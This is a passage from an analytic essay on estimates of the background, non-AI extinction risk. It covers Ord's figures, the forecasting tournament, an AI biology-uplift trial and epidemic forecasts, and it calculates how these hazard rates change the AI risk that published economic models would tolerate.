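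In Ord's estimates, nuclear war makes up about 1% of the non-AI risk, while engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" human-made risks make up about 96%. The "other" group consists of permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird points out that Ord must consider at least some of these five much more dangerous than nuclear war. A dystopia would leave people alive, so some of the 2% risk Ord assigns to this group should not count towards an extinction hazard.

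The figures listed for climate change and nuclear war may also understate their importance, because one danger can make others worse. Ord's rough guess, quoted in Aird's database, is that a century without climate change would have 0.1 to 1 percentage points less existential risk. That is up to ten times the figure listed for climate change. Most of the reduction would come from easing international tensions and freeing people to work on other threats.

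### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate the main risks to humanity. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, which mostly covered events less than two years ahead.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams, where they tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so it rewarded things it could check sooner. According to its post on the AI forecasts, it gave prizes for well-argued reasons. For questions about years after 2030, it also asked participants to predict other people's forecasts and gave higher scores for more accurate predictions.

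The institute kept extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions because it feared that participants might spread dangerous ideas. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute asked about this risk only in surveys before and after the tournament (XPT).

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. In every row except the last, the experts specialise in the danger listed.

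| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters and experts disagree much more about extinction than about catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would kill virtually everyone. For nuclear weapons, this is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. For engineered pathogens, it is about 1% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the last survivors would die, and the physical evidence is weakest on that question. Even the superforecasters'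 2% for nuclear weapons seems high, given that 1.4 billion people still have food in the largest simulated war.

The institute's post on nuclear risk attributes much of the disagreement over nuclear extinction to doubts about nuclear winter models. Forecasters also disagreed about how to estimate the frequency of nuclear war. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two cases in 77 years, while others started from zero because neither attack was large enough to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

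The experts' forecasts about engineered pathogens are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. The later date explains some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their two answers, or may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If they were including AI-released pathogens, part of that 1% is AI risk and should not be counted in the background hazard.

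### Months of argument changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the institute offered money for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that superforecasters and experts did not change each other's forecasts much in four months of discussion. Their forecasts for engineered pathogens moved further apart, with the superforecasters' median falling about tenfold between the two surveys and the experts' rising slightly. This may be partly because some experts dropped out, as 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey and only seven answered the last.

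Some participants blamed the format, in which people exchanged written comments and could wait a week for a reply. The lack of change in estimates still suggests that the groups differed more in their starting assumptions than in their knowledge of the facts.

People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A modeller who takes the AI risk from the most worried forecasters and the background hazard from the least worried is therefore combining two views that few people hold at once.

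Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which might be a reason to trust those estimates. But superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they predicted the answers of other superforecasters well, who are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups clearly outperformed educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI. None of these questions tested whether forecasters can distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

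### Older and newer forecasts

An informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference produced higher estimates. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction before 2100. The median was 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars and 1% for nuclear wars. Participants gave nanotechnology weapons, which nobody had built, a higher chance of causing extinction than nuclear war and pandemics combined. Subtracting the 5 points for AI leaves 14%, or about 0.16% a year.

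Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. If so, the medians are too high. Breaking a general danger into a list of specific ones can also make it seem more likely.

Newer forecasts of nuclear war mostly concern disasters smaller than extinction. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* summarises a panel that considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely source of a nuclear catastrophe. The panel gave a 26% chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would come from such a conflict. It estimated the risk of catastrophe, not extinction. Its members came mainly from the United States, Western Europe and South Asia.

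### How robust the evidence is for each cause

In 2025, Cambridge University Press published a review of what could cause human extinction and how likely it is. The reviewer found the best data for natural dangers and concluded that they are extremely unlikely. For example, astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one this size hits the Earth in the coming century is about one in 120,000. The reviewer cautions that humanity's survival record does not show how natural disasters would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

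The reviewer knew of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. The reviewer also thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone directly, although it would leave humanity less able to deal with the next threat. Pollution, soil loss and the decline of other species could weaken civilisation, but the reviewer found no convincing way for them to cause extinction directly.

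The risk from climate change is less settled. Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while other researchers argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels break up low clouds over the ocean and add about 8°C of warming, though its developers stress that the result is very uncertain.

The review gives no robust probability for engineered pathogens, and it treats technologies that do not exist yet as plausibly the greatest direct risk. Particle physics experiments show how hard it is to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Published estimates of the chance that one collider would destroy the Earth ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million. That case had at least some indirect evidence, because cosmic rays regularly collide at much higher energies without causing a disaster.

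In Ord's table, the largest estimates have the weakest evidence. Natural dangers, including pandemics, contribute about 0.2% of his non-AI risk, while the three human-made categories with hardly any data contribute 96%. Without the "unforeseen" and "other" lines, the risk falls from 8.7% to 3.6% per century, or about 0.037% a year. Omitting those lines would probably be a mistake, since nobody in 1850 could have listed nuclear weapons as a danger of the next century. But the unforeseen line alone accounts for more than a third of the non-AI risk, and no one can check that estimate against evidence.

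### Problems with judging very small probabilities

Estimates of extinction risk can depend greatly on how the question is worded. According to a commenter on the tournament announcement, the institute's public survey found that people's estimates were about a million times lower when they gave odds instead of percentages. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect surprised the staff, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large enough to change a model's results.

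The choice of participants also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams warns that the biorisk experts do not represent their field, partly because the institute sought out people interested in existential risk. About half of all the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who think extinction is too unlikely to discuss might be especially unwilling to spend months forecasting it.

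Aird notes that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's figures, so modellers can't treat agreement between estimates as independent confirmation. The estimates also define the risk differently. Ord's figure for nuclear war includes collapses that leave survivors and covers about twenty more years than the tournament's, yet the tournament's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at more than five times his figure.

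Comparing many uncertain threats introduces another bias. Suppose ten dangers are equally likely, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest of the ten estimates will then usually be about 30 times too high, because it is the one with the largest upward error. This is a reason to be suspicious of the highest estimates in any such list, although some dangers really are much greater than others.

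The method used to combine forecasts can affect an estimate as much as the forecasts themselves. In 2019, Aird recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 8% on the forecasting site Metaculus for the chance that no one would be alive in 2100. A few very high forecasts can raise the mean a lot without affecting the median. Forecasts also vary widely at the low end. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's individual forecasts, puts the 5th percentile for nuclear extinction at about one in 11 million a year, even excluding forecasts of zero.

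If nine of ten forecasters put the extinction risk at 0.01% per century and the other puts it at 10%, the median is 0.01%, the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) is 0.02%, and the ordinary mean is about 1%. If the forecasters are equally credible, the ordinary mean is the right estimate of the chance of extinction this century. A long-run model should instead average the expected time until extinction under each forecast. That average is about 900,000 years, while the mean risk implies about 9,900. The average would be infinite if even one forecaster put the risk at zero.

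Some critics reject such numbers entirely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this case about AI, and titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that data on ordinary harms are weak evidence about the extreme cases that matter. Most of Ord's non-AI total has the same weakness. But leaving the background hazard out of a model because nobody can measure it in effect sets it to zero, which is also a judgement. It is better to run the model with several rates and see whether the conclusion changes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* likewise encourages researchers to use a wider range of methods.

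### Yearly rates without AI

The final table converts these judgements into yearly rates for causes other than AI, assuming that the danger is constant. Much of Ord's non-AI total may instead be transition risk, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also calls step risk. If so, a constant rate overstates the danger after this century.

There are two ways to estimate each group's non-AI extinction risk from the tournament results. For superforecasters, subtracting the median for AI from the all-cause median gives 0.62%. Adding up their medians for the separate non-AI causes, including 0.0043% for natural dangers other than disease, gives only 0.09%. Unlisted dangers may account for some of the gap, and medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of the total.

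The highest rate in the table is about 140 times the lowest. The tournament's figures correspond most closely to the background hazard because they measure extinction rather than existential catastrophe. They are also the lower figures in the table, at about 0.001% to 0.04% a year.

| Source and method | Outcome | Chance over the period | Yearly rate | Expected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, total minus AI | Extinction, 2008–2100 | 14% | 0.16% | 610 years |
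| Ord, non-AI lines combined | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | 8.7% | 0.091% | 1,100 years |
| Ord, total minus AI | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | 6.7% | 0.069% | 1,400 years |
| Tournament experts, total minus AI | Extinction, 2022–2100 | 3% | 0.039% | 2,600 years |
| Tournament experts, nuclear weapons and pathogens | Extinction, 2022–2100 | 1.6% | 0.020% | 5,000 years |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | Extinction, 2022–2100 | 0.62% | 0.0080% | 12,500 years |
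| Superforecasters, separate causes added | Extinction, 2022–2100 | 0.09% | 0.0012% | 87,000 years |

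## Whether AI changes the risk from other causes: trials and forecasts

A model that compares a world with advanced AI to one without it needs a background hazard for each world, because AI may change the risk from other causes. Suppose the hazard without AI is 0.02% a year, the rate implied by the tournament experts' forecasts for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Humanity's expected horizon without AI is then 5,000 years. If AI does not itself cause extinction, the horizon with AI is also 5,000 years if AI does not change that rate, 10,000 years if it halves the rate, and 2,500 years if it doubles the rate. For a planner with no time preference, the loss from doubling the rate is as large as the loss from a 50% chance of immediate extinction.

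Growiec and Prettner assume that the extinction risk from other causes is the same with and without AI. They accept that the case for AI would be stronger under any parameters if AI reduced this risk, but they do not work out what happens if AI increases it. Their limit of about one in 11,400 a year on a lasting extinction risk from AI should still apply in that case, because the planner has no reason to tolerate a higher risk when it comes from people who use AI to make weapons.

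### Which risk an AI-assisted pandemic belongs to

If a group releases a pathogen that it could not have made without AI, a modeller could call this an AI risk, because AI made it possible, or a background risk, because people chose to release it. Either label is defensible, but errors arise when the figures for AI risk and background risk come from sources that classify such cases differently.

Growiec and Prettner study AI takeover but leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say their analysis understates the total risk from AI. A modeller who combined their takeover risk with a background hazard based on past epidemics would not count AI-assisted pandemics.

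Expert forecasts can cause the opposite error, counting the same risk twice. Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of the tournament experts' 1% for engineered pathogens come from pathogens made with AI, and that their 3% for AI includes the same 0.4 points. Adding the two forecasts gives 4%, but the correct total is 3.6%. Leaving pathogens made with AI out of both forecasts would give 3.2%.

The label also affects the size of the loss, because models often treat AI risk as a single gamble and the background hazard as a permanent yearly rate. Misuse that adds 0.01% a year to the risk adds about 1% over a century. Treating it as a one-off risk of 1% shortens a 5,000-year horizon by 50 years, while treating it as a permanent addition to the yearly hazard shortens the horizon by nearly 1,700. For a planner with a 3% time preference, however, the one-off risk causes the larger loss, 1% of the future's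 value compared with about 0.3%.

A modeller can avoid these problems by listing every danger in each world, whatever its label. Pandemics that would require more advanced AI belong only in the world that builds it, while those that people could cause with today's AI belong in both, because today's systems would still exist if nothing more advanced were built. The background hazard therefore includes some misuse of AI.

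### Protection and danger may arrive at different times

AI might lower the extinction risk from other causes through vaccines, enforced nuclear disarmament and settlements on other planets, or raise it through new pathogens and nuclear escalation. Growiec and Prettner see no way to tell in advance which effect would be larger. Bostrom says a superintelligence that shared human goals could advise governments on the consequences of major decisions and help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

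Most of these benefits depend on very advanced AI that works as intended, but some of the dangers could come from much less advanced systems. Bostrom fears bioweapons and major war just before superintelligence, and specialised systems could also control huge swarms of drones or disrupt politics. Medical advances would probably take longer to affect death rates, because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. Bostrom concludes that a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall.

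His comparison concerns deaths from all causes, most of which come from age and illness. It is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because a vaccine that stopped one engineered pandemic might barely change the average death rate but could greatly reduce the danger to humanity. Settlement of other planets would come later still, and is open to Thorstad's objection that a pathogen could reach Mars too.

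If AI raises the risk from other causes before lowering it, planners who expect the same events can still disagree about AI because they discount the future at different rates. Suppose AI raises the hazard from 0.02% to 0.2% a year for ten years, then lowers it to one in 87,000 a year, the upper bound on the risk from natural causes. With no time preference, the expected horizon rises from 5,000 years to about 85,000. With a time preference of 3%, the value of the future falls by about 1%, because the dangerous decade gets almost full weight while the safer millennia after it get very little. Neither figure includes economic growth or the risk of an AI takeover.

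### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help beginners with practical biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

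The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the lack of a larger one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, so the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the lower rates they found. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

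The other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. They added this analysis afterward because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It still makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for beginners like these.

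Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more skilled users might have gained more.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. They gave participants a working laboratory and materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real procedures, so even someone who completed every task might not have been able to carry out the whole project elsewhere. Models have also improved since the trial, in which the newest were released in August 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

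### Forecasts of epidemics

AI's effect on the hazard also depends on how many people would try to cause an epidemic and whether anyone would stop them. Laboratory trials can't measure that, so researchers have asked forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 people, which asked for forecasts before and after the trial results came out.

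The table gives median forecasts of the chance that people cause a major epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The first survey defines a major epidemic as one that kills more than 100,000 people. The second also counts outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

| Survey | Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First, experts only | None | 0.3% |
| First, experts only | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
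| First, experts only | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First, experts only | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Second, before the results | None | 0.3% |
| Second, after the results | None | 0.2% |
| Second, after the results | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The safeguards in the fourth row would remove most of the added risk, but they are demanding. Developers would have to keep their most capable models closed and stop users from getting round the safety measures. The major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

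Most participants in the first survey did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that their forecast should then have risen to 1.5%, but the later second survey again began at 0.3%. The two surveys used different panels, which limits the comparison, but the result suggests that forecasters may give a high test score more weight when they imagine it than after it happens.

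The second panel also overestimated the AI group's success rate in the trial. Its median forecast was 27%, and the actual rate was 5.2%. After learning this, 65 people answered again, of whom 26 lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median changed little compared with the spread of the original forecasts, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%.

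*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers who act alone. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI helped with planning and enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza. The expected increase in deaths would be 12,000 a year. Each additional epidemic would kill an average of about 1.4 million people, less than 0.02% of humanity.

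A modeller who wants to turn any of these forecasts into an extinction hazard needs the chance that such an epidemic kills everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one in 10,000 for pandemics from research. At that rate, raising the annual chance of an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, would add about one in 830,000 a year to extinction risk. For the added risk to reach one in 11,400 a year, the level at which Growiec and Prettner's planner rejects AI, about one in 140 of these epidemics would have to kill everyone. That share seems far too high, since these outbreaks may kill only 100,000 people.

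### Known weapons and new ones

This calculation assumes that AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. Known diseases are unlikely to kill everyone, so the risk of extinction depends more on whether AI helps people create new ones.

The AI company Anthropic separates the two abilities in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the underlying model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion, partly because that model still had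 several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The CB-1 finding is compatible with the trial, because the models are newer and a model might help some people meaningfully without a detectable effect on a small group of beginners. But Anthropic is judging its own products, and MCNAIR, in a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, criticised its dependence on evaluations that need a great deal of human work. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold. The earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the new one requires a substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so findings under the two versions may not be comparable.

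Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, also falls below CB-2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. In one exercise, experts used the model to plan research on viruses that infect bacteria. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. However, graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without AI, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

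A capable model raises the hazard only if someone dangerous can use it. Anthropic gives the public Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and restricts Mythos to approved organisations. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. So the concern is not purely hypothetical, though the company's description does not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

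### Nuclear escalation

AI could also affect the chance of nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the pressure to hand decisions to AI may be strongest in the armed forces, which already use it to identify targets and steer drones. Researchers can test how readily language models escalate by having them play the leaders in a simulated crisis. But these simulations cannot show how often a government would follow a model's advice in a real crisis, when its leaders would fear for their own lives. A model's choices may also change with the next version or a differently worded scenario.

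AI's effect on war would add little to extinction risk unless it made very large wars much more frequent. If such a war happens every 300 years and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, doubling the frequency would add only one in 300,000 to the annual risk of extinction. To add one in 11,400 a year, AI would have to make these wars about 27 times as frequent. If each war had a one in 100 chance of killing everyone, making them 3.6 times as frequent would be enough.

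## How the tolerable AI risk changes with the background hazard

Adding a background hazard to a model can raise the tolerable AI risk from under 0.1% to nearly 50% or leave it almost unchanged. The effect depends mainly on whether successful AI would remove the hazard and on how patient the planner is.

The calculations below put three rates into published models. The lowest is one in 87,000 a year, and the risk of natural extinction is likely below that. The Stern Review's 0.1% a year is close to the rate implied by Ord's separate estimates for causes other than AI. The highest, one in six per century, is Ord's estimate of all existential risk, including AI, so it is probably too high for a background hazard and serves as an extreme case. The published models do not include these rates, so the thresholds below are new calculations from their formulas unless marked as published.

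### A hazard that AI leaves unchanged

Growiec and Prettner consider a one-off risk that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over. If nobody dies, consumption grows at g_AI a year instead of g. A constant hazard m that AI does not affect raises the discount rate from ρ to r = ρ + m in both cases.

With logarithmic utility, each year's welfare starts at u₀ and rises by the growth rate every year. The discounted total is u₀/r + g/r² without AI and u₀/r + g_AI/r² with successful AI. One minus the ratio of these totals is the threshold:

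tolerable AI risk = (g_AI − g) / (r × u₀ + g_AI)

Here u₀, the natural logarithm of today's consumption in multiples of subsistence, is about 10.76. With g at 1.75%, g_AI at 30%, ρ at 3% and no background hazard, the formula gives 45.4%, which matches the published result.

At θ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling, and people in this model already enjoy 99.5% of it. Growth can only close the remaining gap of 0.46%, which shrinks at half the growth rate. To a close approximation:

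tolerable AI risk = 0.0046 × [r/(r + g/2) − r/(r + g_AI/2)]

| Background hazard, unaffected by AI | θ = 1, ρ = 0.2% | θ = 1, ρ = 3% | θ = 1.5, ρ = 0.2% | θ = 1.5, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published) | 87.9% | 45.4% | 0.080% | 0.280% |
| 1 in 87,000 a year | 87.8% | 45.4% | 0.080% | 0.280% |
| 0.1% a year | 85.0% | 44.6% | 0.109% | 0.281% |
| 1 in 6 per century | 82.8% | 44.0% | 0.129% | 0.281% |

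For the patient planner (ρ = 0.2%), a higher background hazard lowers the threshold for tolerable AI risk under logarithmic utility and raises it at θ = 1.5. The threshold is the potential gain from AI divided by the loss from extinction, and a shorter future reduces both. The highest hazard shortens the valued future from 500 years to about 262. Under logarithmic utility, most of the gain from growth lies in the distant future, so the gain falls by 73% while the loss falls by 71%, and the threshold drops slightly.

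At θ = 1.5, most of the gain from AI comes early, so the background hazard reduces it by only 16%, but reduces the value that extinction would destroy by 48%. Because the potential loss shrinks more than the gain, the planner can accept more AI risk.

This pattern reverses once the effective discount rate is high enough. At θ = 1.5, the threshold peaks when r is about 3.6% a year, because a planner more impatient than that begins to neglect even the early gains. A planner with a 3% time preference is already near the peak, so none of the three hazards changes the threshold by more than about 0.001 percentage points.

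Even a background hazard that AI does not affect has a larger effect in the version where AI is certain to kill everyone eventually. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.2%, the planner in the published result accepts AI only if extinction comes at least 3,567 years later. Adding a background extinction risk of one in six per century reduces this minimum to about 1,740 years, since humanity would probably have died out by then anyway. At ρ = 3%, the same risk reduces the minimum only from 196 years to 185.

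The background hazard can also make an infinite value finite. With θ = 0.7, ρ = 3% and AI growth of 10%, the future with successful AI is infinitely valuable, so the published table shows the planner building AI at any risk short of certainty. With a background hazard of one in six per century, the value is finite and the planner accepts a risk of up to 93%. At the faster growth rates in the same column, the value stays infinite under all three hazards.

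### A hazard that successful AI removes

Suppose AI brings no growth at all and only abolishes the background hazard. If every year has the same value, the future is worth 1/(ρ + m) years without AI and 1/ρ with it. The tolerable AI risk is then:

1 − ρ/(ρ + m) = m/(ρ + m)

Removing a hazard of 0.1% a year justifies an AI risk of up to 3.2% at ρ = 3%, and up to 33% at ρ = 0.2%. The thresholds below add growth back into the model, with the planner discounting at ρ + m without AI and at ρ with it.

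| Background hazard, removed by AI | θ = 1, ρ = 0.2% | θ = 1, ρ = 3% | θ = 1.5, ρ = 0.2% | θ = 1.5, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published) | 87.9% | 45.4% | 0.08% | 0.28% |
| 1 in 87,000 a year | 88.0% | 45.4% | 0.65% | 0.32% |
| 0.1% a year | 93.1% | 47.2% | 33% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 6 per century | 95.0% | 48.6% | 48% | 6.0% |

Under logarithmic utility, the planner already accepts some extinction risk in exchange for growth, and removing the background hazard raises the tolerable AI risk by only a few percentage points. At θ = 1.5, growth is worth so little that safety from other dangers quickly becomes the main reason to build AI as the background hazard rises. At θ = 2, the published threshold for a 3% discount rate is 0.00115%. If AI removed just the natural hazard of one in 87,000 a year, that threshold would be 34 times as high.

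Growiec and Prettner left out the hazard that AI could remove because they considered it far smaller than the danger from AI. By their own estimates, humanity would last 300,000 years if it faced only natural causes of extinction, but nuclear and biological weapons would shorten that to 30,000 or 3,000 years. If AI removed the whole hazard, the highest tolerable AI risk at θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3% would rise from the 0.28% in their results to 0.39% (for 30,000 years) or 1.4% (for 3,000 years). At ρ = 0.2%, it would rise from 0.08% to 1.7% or 14%.

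The background hazard is large enough to affect the threshold even if AI is far more dangerous. Comparing the yearly danger from other causes with the danger from AI understates this effect, because the planner's gain from removing a hazard accumulates over the whole valued future. With a time preference of 0.2% a year, that future is 500 years long, and a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a large risk over that time.

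At ρ = 3%, a removable hazard of about one in 12,000 a year would double the 0.28% threshold. A permanent new hazard of about the same size, created by AI, would cancel the benefit of growth and reduce the threshold to zero. This is close to the published limit of one in 11,400 a year for a lasting AI risk, which is slightly higher because that risk takes time to reach its maximum.

The same exercise has a smaller effect in the second of Jones's models, which values a year of life much less and so tolerates more AI risk from the start. With θ = 2, AI growth of 10% and no change in the death rate, the published threshold is 4.9%. A background hazard of one in six per century raises it to 5.0% if AI doesn't affect the hazard, and to 13% if AI can remove it. A removable hazard of 0.1% a year raises it to 9.6%. Jones's very patient planner accepts a 91% AI risk in return for halved mortality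 and infinite consumption, but a hazard of one in six per century that AI doesn't affect lowers that threshold to about 70%.

### Partial, delayed or uncertain removal

AI may not end every other threat at once. If it only lowers the hazard from m to m′, the formula for the tolerable AI risk without growth becomes (m − m′)/(ρ + m). With growth included and θ = 1.5, halving a hazard of one in six per century gives a threshold of 3.1% at ρ = 3% and 24% at ρ = 0.2%, about half the thresholds for removing the hazard completely.

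Delay matters much more to an impatient planner. If AI takes 20 years to remove the same hazard, perhaps because defences against pandemics take time to build, the threshold falls from 6.0% to 3.4% at ρ = 3%. At ρ = 0.2%, it falls only from 48% to 46%, since nearly all the benefit comes more than 20 years from now.

The benefit also shrinks if the danger would have passed without AI. Suppose the hazard stays at one in six per century for a hundred years and then disappears, an extreme version of the time of perils. The patient planner's threshold drops from 48% to 15%, because AI now saves humanity from only one dangerous century instead of endless ones. For a planner with no time preference, the limit is that century's risk of one in six. The impatient planner's threshold hardly changes, at 5.8%, because that planner gives little weight to anything after the first hundred years.

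Even a small chance that AI removes a hazard can largely determine the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that successful AI eliminates a hazard of one in six per century and a 90% chance that it has no effect on it. At θ = 1.5, the patient planner's threshold rises from 0.13% if removal is impossible to 8.5%, and the impatient planner's rises from 0.28% to 0.88%. Nobody has good evidence on whether the chance of removal is 1%, 10% or 50%, so a patient planner's threshold depends largely on a guess about what superintelligence could do.

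If a removable hazard is equally likely to be one in 87,000 a year or one in six per century, the patient planner should tolerate an AI risk of up to 24%, the average of the thresholds for the two hazard rates. Averaging the hazard rates before calculating a threshold gives 32%, which is too high because it undervalues a world without AI, which might already be quite safe.

### When waiting makes AI safer

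The thresholds so far come from a choice between building AI now and never building it. Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as a minimalist account of timing, allows humanity to wait. The planner wants only to maximise the chance of reaching a safe future with the help of aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals fit human interests. If humanity deploys AI after t years, and the risk that it kills everyone is then q, the chance of success is:

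e^(−mt) × (1 − q)

The first part is the chance of surviving other dangers while waiting, and the second is the chance that deployment goes well. Safety research lowers q at a proportional rate of λ a year. Another year of waiting therefore reduces the AI risk by about λq, but a background catastrophe destroys a share m of the 1 − q chance of success. The planner should wait as long as λq is greater than m(1 − q), and deploy when they are equal:

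q = m/(m + λ)

The table assumes that AI risk is 10% today and that λ = 0.1, so safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The last column combines the risk while waiting with the risk at deployment.

| Background hazard | Deploy when AI risk reaches | Best wait | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.011% | 68 years | 0.09% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.99% | 23 years | 3.3% |
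| 1 in 6 per century | 1.8% | 17 years | 4.8% |

The rate of safety progress, λ, matters as much as the background hazard. With a hazard of one in six per century, the tolerable AI risk falls to 0.36% if λ is 0.5 and rises to 15% if λ is 0.01. It is higher when safety progress is slow because waiting longer then mostly exposes humanity to other dangers.

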